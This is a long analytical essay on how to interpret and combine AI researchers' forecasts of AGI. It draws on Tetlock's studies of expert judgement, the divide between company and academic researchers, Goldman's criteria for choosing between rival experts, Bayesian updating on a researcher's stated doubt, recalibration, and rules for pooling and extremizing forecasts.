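The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts' forecasts, which he reported in a 2005 book. The experts predicted political and economic events, such as whether a country would hold together or how fast an economy would grow. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, and *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) says the project ran for almost 20 years. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

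Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, meaning how well they distinguished events that later happened from those that didn't. He also compared them with well-informed non-specialists and with simple rules, such as assuming the current trend would continue.

The experts were badly overconfident. A review quoted in a library's entry for *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, says that about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened. Simple extrapolation predicted better than they did. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that specialists did better than undergraduates but only about as well as people answering outside their own field. Knowing a lot about politics helped, but specialist knowledge of the country in question added little.

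How the experts thought mattered more. Those who drew on many ideas and criticised their own views, whom Tetlock called "foxes", forecast better than the "hedgehogs", who stuck to one big theory. Experts with a strong need for definite answers were especially likely to overstate how much they beat chance, above all on long-range questions in their own field. A researcher who derives a date for AGI from a single theory of intelligence is in much the same position as the hedgehogs, whether the theory implies that scaling must work or that it can't.

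The study may have been too hard on the experts, as the economist Bryan Caplan argued. If most of its questions were difficult even for specialists, it couldn't show how far ahead they would be on easier ones. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that it gave the experts little reason to do their best, because they were anonymous and nobody publicly won or lost. AI Impacts' surveys have a similar weakness, because they pay researchers for taking part, not for accuracy.

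People can forecast better when someone scores their predictions. From 2011 to 2013, an American intelligence agency ran a tournament with more than 200 questions about world events. The winning team found that training its forecasters to avoid common errors improved their accuracy by about 10%. Each year it also put the best 2% of its forecasters into separate teams, and these superforecasters showed no sign of falling back towards the average. Forecasting is therefore partly a separate skill that people can practise. AI researchers can learn it, but their ordinary work gives them little practice.

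Tetlock's findings apply only partly to AI researchers, because his experts mostly watched events that other people controlled, while AI researchers help produce the events they are predicting. A researcher who knows that their company will train a much larger model in the spring has useful information about benchmark scores in the autumn. In the 2022 tournament, experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions, which fits this explanation, though the experts may simply have been more optimistic. Hedgehogs also tended to predict too much change, according to LeCompte, whereas AI experts have mostly predicted too little progress on benchmarks. Tetlock's study is therefore a good reason to widen a researcher's range of dates, but not to move the range earlier or later.

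### The divide between companies and universities

Even researchers with similar training disagree, and where they work seems to matter. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. They discussed AI automating AI research, and whether this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. Seven of the 25 worked at one of the leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

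Most of the staff at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. The academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ones will prove groundbreaking.

Opinions did not split neatly between academics and other researchers. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, and only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked elsewhere. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a leading company expected slow, visible change. Doubting explosive growth is also different from doubting AGI, since someone could expect AGI by 2032 and still think a chip shortage would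 prevent explosive growth.

The sample can't show how large the divide is across the profession. Ten of the participants were recruited through personal recommendations and professional contacts, and only one of the interviewers sorted the answers into themes. But the participants described very different workplaces. All the participants from leading companies said that they regularly discussed these scenarios at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that anyone who raised them at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

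### Private information, selection and incentives

Private information could explain the divide. Company staff use models months before anyone else, and a researcher who had left one of the leading companies told Field and colleagues that people inside them remember which objections from two or four years ago turned out to be false. If this is the main cause, forecasters should give the staff's views more weight. But once a company releases a model, academics can use it too, so a lead of six months or a year should mostly help staff predict the next year or so. It is less likely to explain a disagreement about whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2060.

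The divide might instead come from selection, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to want a job building it. Participants at the companies said "deep believers" often move there from universities. Suppose 100 researchers have the same evidence, and 50 expect AGI early and 50 late. If 20 of the early group and five of the late group join companies, 80% of company researchers will expect AGI early, compared with 40% of those who stay in universities. Nobody has changed their mind or learned anything, so a forecaster would learn nothing about AGI from the difference between the two workplaces.

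Incentives could have the same effect. Company staff may gain from early dates and academics from doubtful ones, and either group may come to believe what suits it. The three explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results if someone follows the same researchers over time:

| What to check | Private information | Selection | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before and after joining a company | Change after joining and become more accurate | Were already early before joining | Become earlier after joining but no more accurate |
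| Academics' forecasts after a company releases a model | Move towards those of company staff | Stay about as far apart as before | Stay about as far apart as before |
| Forecasts of next year's results | Company staff are more accurate | Neither group has a lasting advantage | Each group errs in the direction that suits it |
| Anonymous forecasts with prizes for accuracy | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |

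The interviews offer a little of this evidence. Participants were anonymous by default, so company staff had less reason to give answers that would please investors, yet the divide still appeared. This makes it less likely that staff were repeating marketing they don't believe, though their views could still be sincere wishful thinking. The four people who had left leading companies had mixed views, but four is too few to show whether leaving a company changes people's minds.

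Differences in workplace can't explain all of the disagreement about timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They must be interpreting the data differently, so giving every academic a year's experience at a company wouldn't end the disagreement.

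### Choosing between a professor and a company employee

A forecaster often has to weigh the views of two people rather than two groups. For example, Ruth, a professor, might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, while Omar, who works at a leading AI company, gives it 60%. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a non-expert can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

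**Arguments.** A non-expert usually can't check technical claims about training methods, but can see whether each side answers the other. If Omar answers every obstacle Ruth raises and she can't answer his replies, he probably knows the subject better. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show skill at debating. When the subject is AI, this test also favours Ruth, because she can show all her evidence while Omar's best evidence may be a confidential result. He could therefore lose the argument even if he is right.

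**Agreement.** Ruth can point to the 76% in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and Omar can point to most of his colleagues. How much these numbers add depends on how independently people formed their opinions. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Participants told Field and colleagues that their coworkers tended to think as they did, so agreement among ten people at Omar's company is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately, and the same is true of Ruth's department.

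David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not always true. It might fail when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If several careful researchers looked into the subject and each decided to trust Omar, their choices would be some evidence for his date, even though they only repeat it.

**Appraisals by other experts.** Ruth has a professorship and perhaps some prizes, and Omar passed a difficult hiring process. These achievements show that other experts rate their technical work highly. But those experts assessed papers and code, and probably never looked at a forecast.

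**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may, for instance, have mainly funded studies of drugs that already looked promising, but the gap is large enough to justify checking who funded a study.

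Omar's company needs investors and talented recruits, and both are easier to attract if AGI seems close. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors' expectations is a key part of raising it. Omar also gains personally if he owns shares.

Ruth also has interests. If she works on a rival method, her grants and students depend on people believing that language models have limits. Marcus, for example, has long argued for explicit symbols. A well-known doubter also has a reputation to protect. Ruth's profession rewards criticism even if she has no rival method. One professor told the interviewers that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

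These interests don't always bias people in the expected direction. Excitement about AI brings money to university departments too, and Goldman notes that a whole field may exaggerate its results to outsiders to get funding. Company staff could have a reason to play down progress if they feared regulation.

A motive doesn't show that a claim is false. If Ruth shows that a benchmark's questions had leaked into the training data, her finding is just as sound if she wanted the benchmark to fail. If Omar's company publishes a model and it does what he said it would, his shares in the company don't make his claim less true. Motives matter most when a forecaster has only someone's word to go on. A statement can also be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. An employee who admits that progress inside the company has stalled deserves particular attention, and so does a critic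 who moves a date earlier, as Chollet did in September 2026.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise, because non-experts can check predictions they couldn't have made themselves. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can predict it today, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A track record is most convincing when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. Predicting a benchmark score to within a point or two is therefore more impressive than correctly predicting that it would rise.

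Neither Ruth nor Omar can have a track record on AGI itself, but a forecaster can ask both for probabilities on nearer events. One company researcher gave Field and colleagues something close to a testable forecast. The researcher's plans assumed that the 50% time horizon would keep doubling about every four months, and he or she guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away, which means 20 months, or about April or May 2027. If Omar made ten forecasts like this and most came true, a forecaster should trust him more about the following year. Those results would support his 60% by 2035 much less, since the AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI early were no better at forecasting benchmarks than those who expected it late.

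### What to ask each group

Company staff are best placed to say what the next models will do and whether a new training method is working. They also have the best view of how much AI is speeding up AI research, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes as the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. The programmers in METR's first trial wrongly expected AI to speed them up, so measurements of this effect would be better than impressions, but companies may not want to share such measurements with competitors. Outsiders could also fall further behind company staff in what they know. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use.

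Academics are better placed to check what companies publish. They can ask whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, whether a result holds up when someone else repeats it, and what an unfashionable method might achieve. Nobody at the company can stop them from publishing the answer. Academics' skepticism is most useful when they identify a particular obstacle. They know much less about unreleased systems, so when an academic says that AI can't do something, a forecaster should find out which model they tried.

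Neither job teaches anyone to predict AGI decades ahead. The date depends partly on how long investors keep funding it and how fast factories can make chips, and an economist or an experienced forecaster may know more about both. A forecaster would do better to ask Omar what his company's models will be able to do next spring, and Ruth which obstacles will remain, than to ask either of them when AGI will arrive.

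## How much should one stated doubt change a probability?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will be able to learn a job over several months without its developer retraining it, and an AI researcher named Vera says she doubts it. The forecaster knows roughly what Vera is like but can't check her reasons, and wants to know what the new probability should be.

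Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. To use it here, the forecaster needs to estimate how likely Vera was to voice this doubt if the milestone is going to arrive by 2030, and how likely she was to voice it if it isn't.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. As before, A is the event, D is the discovery of the doubt and K is everything else the forecaster knows. The rule is

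odds(A | K, D) = odds(A | K) × P(D | A, K) / P(D | not A, K).

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the chance that Vera would voice her doubt if the milestone arrives, divided by the chance that she would voice it if the milestone doesn't arrive. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The new probability equals the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

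Vera doubts most predictions of progress. The forecaster thinks she would voice doubt about this milestone in 75% of the possible futures in which it arrives by 2030, and in 90% of those in which it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.90, or 0.83. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 0.83 gives new odds of 0.36, or a probability of about 26%.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the milestone arrives in 300, and Vera voices doubt in 225 of them. She also voices doubt in 630 of the other 700. Once she has voiced doubt, only those 855 futures remain possible, and the milestone arrives in 225 of them, or 26%.

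Suppose instead that the doubt comes from Tom, who would voice it in 20% of the futures where the milestone arrives and 80% of those where it doesn't. His likelihood ratio is 0.25, so the estimate falls from 30% to about 10%. Tom's doubt has more effect than Vera's even if they used the same words and she sounded much more certain, because he is four times as likely to voice it when the milestone isn't coming, whereas she doubts almost as often either way.

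Tom's doubt is evidence about 2030 because some present facts affect both what he thinks and what will happen. If experiments on this kind of learning keep failing, Tom is more likely to be doubtful and the milestone is less likely to arrive on time. If a researcher's opinions don't respond to such facts, their doubt has a likelihood ratio of 1, however much they know.

The same ratio moves forecasters by different amounts if they start from different probabilities. Tom's doubt would take one forecaster from 70% to 37% and another from 5% to just over 1%. Two people can therefore agree on how much weight Tom's doubt deserves and still disagree, after hearing him, about how likely the milestone is.

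### Judging what a researcher's words are worth

Forecasters have to judge the likelihood ratio for themselves. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) traces this approach to Peter Morris, who compared consulting an expert to running an experiment. The expert's opinion is the result, and the forecaster judges how likely that result was under each possibility. If the forecaster thinks the expert is incompetent, the opinion is about equally likely either way, so the forecaster's probability stays about the same.

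An example from forensic science shows why listeners can't take an expert's words at face value. Firearms examiners compare used cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and sometimes report "inconclusive", which sounds like no evidence at all. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, cite a test whose organisers knew the true answers. Examiners reported "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 comparisons where the same gun had fired both cases, and in 735 of 2,180 where different guns had. "Inconclusive" was about 33 times as common when the guns were different, so it is fairly strong evidence against a match.

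A researcher's "unlikely" might also be stronger or weaker evidence than it sounds. The best way to find out would be to compare, across many past milestones, how often the researcher doubted those that arrived on time with how often they doubted those that didn't. An expert's confidence and prestige can't replace this comparison, as Lund and Iyer point out. Strong words can still be informative if a researcher saves them for strong evidence. If a researcher would call a milestone "impossible by 2030" in 10% of the futures where it arrives by then and 30% of those where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio for that phrase is one third. "Unlikely" from the same person would have a different ratio.

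When an expert's track record is unknown, the likelihood ratio for their opinion should usually be modest. Lund and Iyer imagine a layperson, Alice, who hears an examiner declare a fingerprint match but doesn't know how often he is right. She assumes he has some skill but is open-minded about how much, which gives her a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a match. When she sees the results of about 10,000 test comparisons, the ratio rises to 358. Fewer tests with the same error rates would have raised it less.

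No AI researcher has anything like 10,000 resolved forecasts. Alice's ratio of 4 depends on her assumptions, so it isn't a standard figure for unknown experts, but it gives a sense of scale. Tom's ratio of 0.25 is equally strong in the other direction. That is already quite a generous weight to give a researcher with no forecasting record.

### Habitual skeptics and changes of mind

Vera's doubt can't move the forecast far, even if she is a brilliant scientist. She would voice it in 75% of the futures where the milestone arrives, and she can't voice it in more than 100% of the others, so the likelihood ratio for her doubt can't be below 0.75. That means it can't lower the 30% forecast below about 24%. The more likely someone is to express a doubt even when the milestone is going to arrive, the less a forecaster can learn from hearing it.

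Vera's statement would be more informative if she said she expected the milestone by 2030. Assuming she always says either that she doubts it or that she expects it, she would say she expects it in 25% of the futures where it arrives by then and 10% of those where it doesn't. That ratio of 2.5 would raise the estimate from 30% to 52%. Her doubt lowers the forecast by 4 percentage points, and hearing that she expects the milestone would raise it by 22. The expected change before she speaks is still zero, because the forecaster gave the larger change only a 14.5% chance.

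*Calibrate Your Ad Response* applies the rule about predictable revisions to car adverts. If you expect adverts to make you like a car more on average, you are reacting wrongly to them. A forecaster makes the same mistake by lowering an estimate every time a researcher expresses doubt but never raising it when a researcher turns out to have none.

*Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) models a similar effect with newspapers that endorse presidential candidates. Each newspaper endorses the Democrat if its information about the candidates is favourable enough to clear the newspaper's own threshold. A left-leaning newspaper has a low threshold, so readers learn little when it endorses a Democrat. A skeptical researcher has a high threshold for expecting a milestone soon. Only strong evidence clears it, so the researcher may still doubt the milestone when the evidence is fairly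 good.

Knight and Chiang then compared readers' voting intentions before and after endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 American elections. Their model gave The New York Times a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and estimated that its endorsement of Al Gore won over less than 1% of its readers. Surprising endorsements in the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times won over about 3%. These effects are small and uncertain, and the pattern wasn't statistically significant for 2000 alone. They also show only how readers reacted, not whether they were right to. The reason to give surprising endorsements more weight comes from the probabilities, and *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) makes the same case for political leaders. When a biased adviser unexpectedly recommends against a policy, the leader can learn something a neutral adviser couldn't have told them.

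A change of mind is less informative if the researcher often changes their mind, or if something other than evidence might explain the change, such as a new job at an AI company. The forecaster should ask how likely the change would have been if the milestone were not coming.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier after Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, which was out of character for him. Someone who hadn't heard about the scores could have learned a lot from that change. But a forecaster who had already raised an estimate because of the scores shouldn't raise it again by the same amount because Chollet had seen them too. His revision adds only his judgement that the scores reflect real progress, which is some further evidence because he knows the test's weaknesses well.

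A researcher's doubt can lower a forecast too much if it rests on evidence the forecaster has already counted. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 50% chance, then learns that a system has failed an important test. The failure is half as likely if the milestone is coming as if it isn't, so it halves the odds and the estimate falls to 33%. A researcher then expresses doubt and cites the failed test. If the forecaster halves the odds again, the estimate falls to 20%, although both updates rest on the same test.

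Bayes' rule avoids this because K appears in both parts of the likelihood ratio. Once the forecaster knows about the failed test, K includes it, so the ratio depends on how likely the researcher was to be doubtful *given that the test had failed*. If almost any researcher would be doubtful after such a result, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should stay near 33%.

If the truth affects a researcher's opinion only through a certain argument, a forecaster who fully understands that argument learns nothing more from the opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. The pavement is slippery for 90% of the time that the sprinkler runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should give 90%,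 and learning that it is also night doesn't change that, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

In practice, a forecaster rarely understands the whole argument. Yudkowsky accepts that an expert is more likely to know about any counterevidence and may judge a difficult step using experience the listener doesn't have. One of his readers added that published arguments are often only a small part of what convinced the person making them. Researchers' doubts therefore deserve some weight even after a forecaster has read their papers, but usually much less than before.

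A forecaster should also consider how the doubtful researcher was chosen. Suppose a journalist contacts 20 researchers like Tom and quotes one who is doubtful. If the researchers form their opinions independently, the chance that at least one is doubtful is about 99% if the milestone is coming and almost 100% if it isn't. Finding one doubter among the 20 therefore leaves the estimate at almost exactly 30%, whereas Tom's own doubt would lower it to 10% if the forecaster had decided in advance to ask him. Thousands of people work on AI, so someone looking for a doubtful researcher will almost certainly find one.

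### Correcting a stated probability

Researchers sometimes give a probability instead of just expressing doubt. If their past probabilities have been consistently too low or too cautious, a forecaster can try to correct the new one. The usual method works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale 50% is zero, and 30% and 70% are equally far from it on opposite sides. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use the formula

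corrected log-odds = log δ + γ × stated log-odds,

which is the same as multiplying δ by the stated odds raised to the power γ. The number δ shifts every forecast in the same direction, and γ stretches forecasts away from 50% or squeezes them towards it. If both equal 1, nothing changes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A shift corrects prices that are too high or too low overall, and a stretch with γ above 1 corrects prices that are too close to 50%.

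The table shows what happens with a δ of 2, which doubles the odds, and a γ of 1.5:

| Stated | Shift only | Stretch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 4% | 7% |
| 30% | 46% | 22% | 36% |
| 70% | 82% | 78% | 88% |

If a researcher has been too skeptical about AI, their probabilities need to be raised. Stretching them away from 50% would instead lower a 30% forecast, so a forecaster has to know whether the researcher tends to be too skeptical or to stay too close to 50%.

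Guthrie and Franck choose the values of δ and γ that make the recorded outcomes most probable. They demonstrate this with hockey, where one season has hundreds of games. Their calculation assumes the outcomes are independent.

Forecasts about AI have far fewer known outcomes. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities between 9% and 44% to four AI results that all happened. The shift that best fits those four results alone would be infinitely large and would turn every forecast into 100%, because the sample contains nothing that failed to happen. Adding more benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because their scores tend to rise together. Ten results might contain little more information than two or three independent ones.

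Medical researchers have worked out how much data this kind of correction needs. An example in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* is a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Estimating its stretch with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide takes 949 patients, of whom 408 deteriorate. The interval's width shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so with the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions it would be about 1.5 even if the questions were all independent. A group that needed no correction could easily appear to need a stretch of 0.5 or 1.5.

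A forecaster with so little data can still make part of the correction. If a short record suggests doubling the odds, a more cautious forecaster could multiply them by 1.4, which would raise a 30% probability to 38% instead of 46%. The size of the correction depends on how much the forecaster judges the record can be trusted.

The correction may also fail on a different kind of question. In *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), forecasters were very well calibrated on events with a fixed time. But for events the study classes as time-varying, their forecasts averaged 79% when the expected figure was 70%. A correction that works for benchmark scores on a fixed date could therefore be wrong for the date when AGI arrives.

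A correction fitted to recent years may fail if progress slows, because it assumes that AI will go on surprising people in the same direction. Suppose that events to which researchers give 30% happen 46% of the time when progress is fast, but only 20% of the time when it is slow. In a slow period, correcting 30% to 46% would make the forecast less accurate. A forecaster who thinks the next period is equally likely to be fast or slow should say 33%, only three points above the researchers' figure. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* reports that corrections of this form usually make a group's forecasts more accurate, but warns that they can go wrong when the group starts from a biased view.

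### What if the numbers are invented?

Nobody has measured how often Vera or Tom would voice doubt in futures that haven't happened. A critic could reasonably object that a forecaster can pick percentages to get any answer, and that the arithmetic only makes a guess look scientific.

A forecaster can test this by using ranges. Valsecchi describes a model in which people who don't understand a source well use a set of likelihoods instead of a single one. The table does this for an estimate that starts at 30%, using the highest and lowest ratios that each pair of ranges allows:

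| What the forecaster hears | Chance if the milestone arrives | Chance if it doesn't | The 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habitual skeptic is doubtful | 70–90% | 90–95% | 24–30% |
| The same skeptic expects the milestone | 10–30% | 5–10% | 30–72% |
| A selective researcher is doubtful | 10–40% | 60–90% | 5–22% |
| A researcher is doubtful because of facts already counted | 80–90% | 90–95% | 27–30% |

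Some conclusions hold for every choice within these ranges. The selective researcher's doubt lowers the estimate more than the habitual skeptic's. The habitual skeptic's doubt lowers it by at most about 6 points, and a doubt based on facts already counted lowers it by at most about 4.

Forecasters often can't determine exactly how much to change the probability. After the selective researcher's doubt, the answer could be 5% or 22%, so reporting 10% without a range would suggest far too much precision. The effect of the skeptic's change of mind is even less certain. It may leave the estimate unchanged or more than double it, because the effect depends on the ratio of two small probabilities that nobody can judge well. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a surprising change of mind could matter more than another doubt, but needs to know why the person changed their mind before deciding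 how much it matters.

These results also depend on the ranges. Someone who thinks Vera would be doubtful in only 40% of the futures where the milestone arrives should get a different answer, but that disagreement is about Vera, and her past statements can help settle it.

A forecaster who hears a doubt and moves from 30% to 20% "by feel" has used a likelihood ratio of 0.58, even without calculating it. They can check the change by asking whether the researcher would be only 58% as likely to voice this doubt if the milestone were coming as if it weren't. For Vera the answer is no, since her ratio can't be below 0.75, so the forecaster has moved too far.

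## How should conflicting forecasts be combined?

A forecaster who consults several researchers usually gets several probabilities. In principle Bayes' rule covers this case too, but the forecaster would have to judge how likely every combination of answers was, which is hard with three researchers and practically impossible with 1,580. A simpler alternative is a pooling rule, a formula that turns several probabilities into one.

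Suppose Ines, Jonas and Mei estimate the chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035 at 5%, 20% and 60%, respectively. Common pooling rules give results between 12% and 28%, and the best rule depends on why the three disagree.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by how many there are:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

For the three researchers this gives 28%. The median is the middle answer, 20%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the *n*th root:

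pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The researchers' odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0197, and its cube root is 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 21%.

The last two rules give nearly the same result here, but only by coincidence. The table shows what happens if Ines lowers her forecast to 0.1%.

| Rule | Ines says 5% | Ines says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | 27% |
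| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 7% |

The arithmetic mean and the median make little use of Ines's evidence if it is strong, but the geometric mean lets her decide the result almost alone even if she is merely overconfident. If she answered 0%, the pooled figure would be 0% whatever Jonas and Mei said. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean in his reanalysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%.

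An advantage of the geometric mean is that the forecaster can pool before or after new evidence arrives and get the same result. If a failed experiment halves everyone's odds, the pooled odds also halve. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first and then halving the odds gives 16.5%, while halving each researcher's odds and then pooling gives 18.8%. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that geometric pooling can match a full Bayesian treatment of other people's opinions. If everyone starts from the same prior, arithmetic averaging can't do this under standard assumptions, except in trivial cases.

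The arithmetic mean suits disagreements in which one researcher is right and the others are wrong, rather than each having part of the answer. If the forecaster thinks each of the three researchers is equally likely to be the one who understands AI progress correctly, the chance of AGI by 2035 is a third of 5% plus a third of 20% plus a third of 60%, which is 28%. Disagreements about AGI are often of this kind. If Ines thinks present methods can't produce AGI and Mei thinks they can, they can't both be right.

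Tests of the rules for combining forecasts disagree. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared them on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, with a penalty that is larger when a forecast gave less probability to the actual outcome. The average penalty was 0.410 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.418 for the median and 0.439 for the arithmetic mean. But in a test in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, the arithmetic mean beat the alternatives, including averages of odds, unless the organisers could pick out the best experts in advance. Neither test can show which rule works best for forecasting dates decades away.

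Including old forecasts can reduce accuracy more than choosing a poor rule for combining them. In Sevilla's comparison, giving more weight to recent forecasts cut the geometric mean's penalty from 0.410 to 0.370, a bigger improvement than switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. Someone pooling the AI Impacts answers from December 2024 with opinions from autumn 2026 should probably give the newer opinions more weight.

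### Pushing the pooled figure further

Forecasters sometimes extremize a pooled probability, or push it further from 50%. They usually do this by raising the odds to a power greater than 1, as in the correction already described for a single researcher's forecasts. A power of 1.5 turns the pooled odds of 0.27 into 0.14, so the probability falls from 21% to 12%. That is lower than either Jonas's or Mei's figure, so the forecaster needs a good reason to do it.

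*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example where extremizing is right. A coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts each watch a different flip and see heads, so each correctly gives a two-thirds chance of heads next time. Any average of their answers is also two thirds, but someone who knew about both flips should say three quarters. Extremizing the pooled odds of 2 by raising them to the power 1.58 gives odds of about 3, or three quarters. If both experts had watched the same flip, two thirds would already be correct and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

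How far to extremize the average forecast therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, show that when forecasters share information, it can even be right to move the average in the opposite direction. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same benchmark results, so a forecaster has little reason to extremize their answers much.

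Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another reason for extremizing, which applies to arithmetic means. If the right answer is 99%, a careless forecaster can be at most one point too high but could be 50 points too low, so random mistakes pull the average towards the middle. But they also found groups for which the best power was below 1, which makes the average less extreme, presumably because the members' forecasts were already too extreme.

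Extremizing also makes forecasts worse when forecasters share a bias. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave a 25% chance to the MMLU result that later happened. Raising their odds to the power of 1.5 would have turned this into 16%, making the error larger. Extremizing treats agreement as a sign that several people have found separate evidence, but they may all have made the same mistake.

It isn't obvious that 50% is the right probability to extremize away from. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure extremeness from the probability that everyone would have given before seeing their own evidence. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so by this measure a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, though it is closer to 50%. If Ines, Jonas and Mei had all started from a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, their pooled 21% would suggest that their evidence mostly favoured AGI by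 that date. Extremizing away from 10% with the same power would raise the figure to 30% instead of lowering it to 12%.

The starting point mattered in Sevilla's test. Extremizing the recency-weighted forecasts away from 50% with the best single power, about 1.55, cut the penalty from 0.370 to 0.350. Extremizing them away from 36%, the share of Metaculus questions that had resolved "yes", cut it to 0.340, but Sevilla admits he knew this share only in hindsight. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI, and people who disagree about the forecast will probably disagree about the starting point too. Leaving the pooled figure alone seems safer than extremizing it in a direction that depends on the starting point chosen.

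### How many opinions are 1,580 answers worth?

Averaging forecasts works because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out, but it can't remove mistakes they share. If every researcher overlooks the same coming breakthrough, the average won't reflect it.

A formula from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* people's errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. Averaging these people's estimates is then as accurate as averaging

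n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* and never passes it.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,580 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,580 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the errors in researchers' forecasts have a correlation of only 0.2, the average of the 1,580 answers in the latest AI Impacts survey is about as accurate as the average of five independent answers. Suppose one researcher's date is typically wrong by 20 years. The average of 1,580 dates would typically be wrong by about six months if the errors were independent, but by nine years if their correlation were 0.2.

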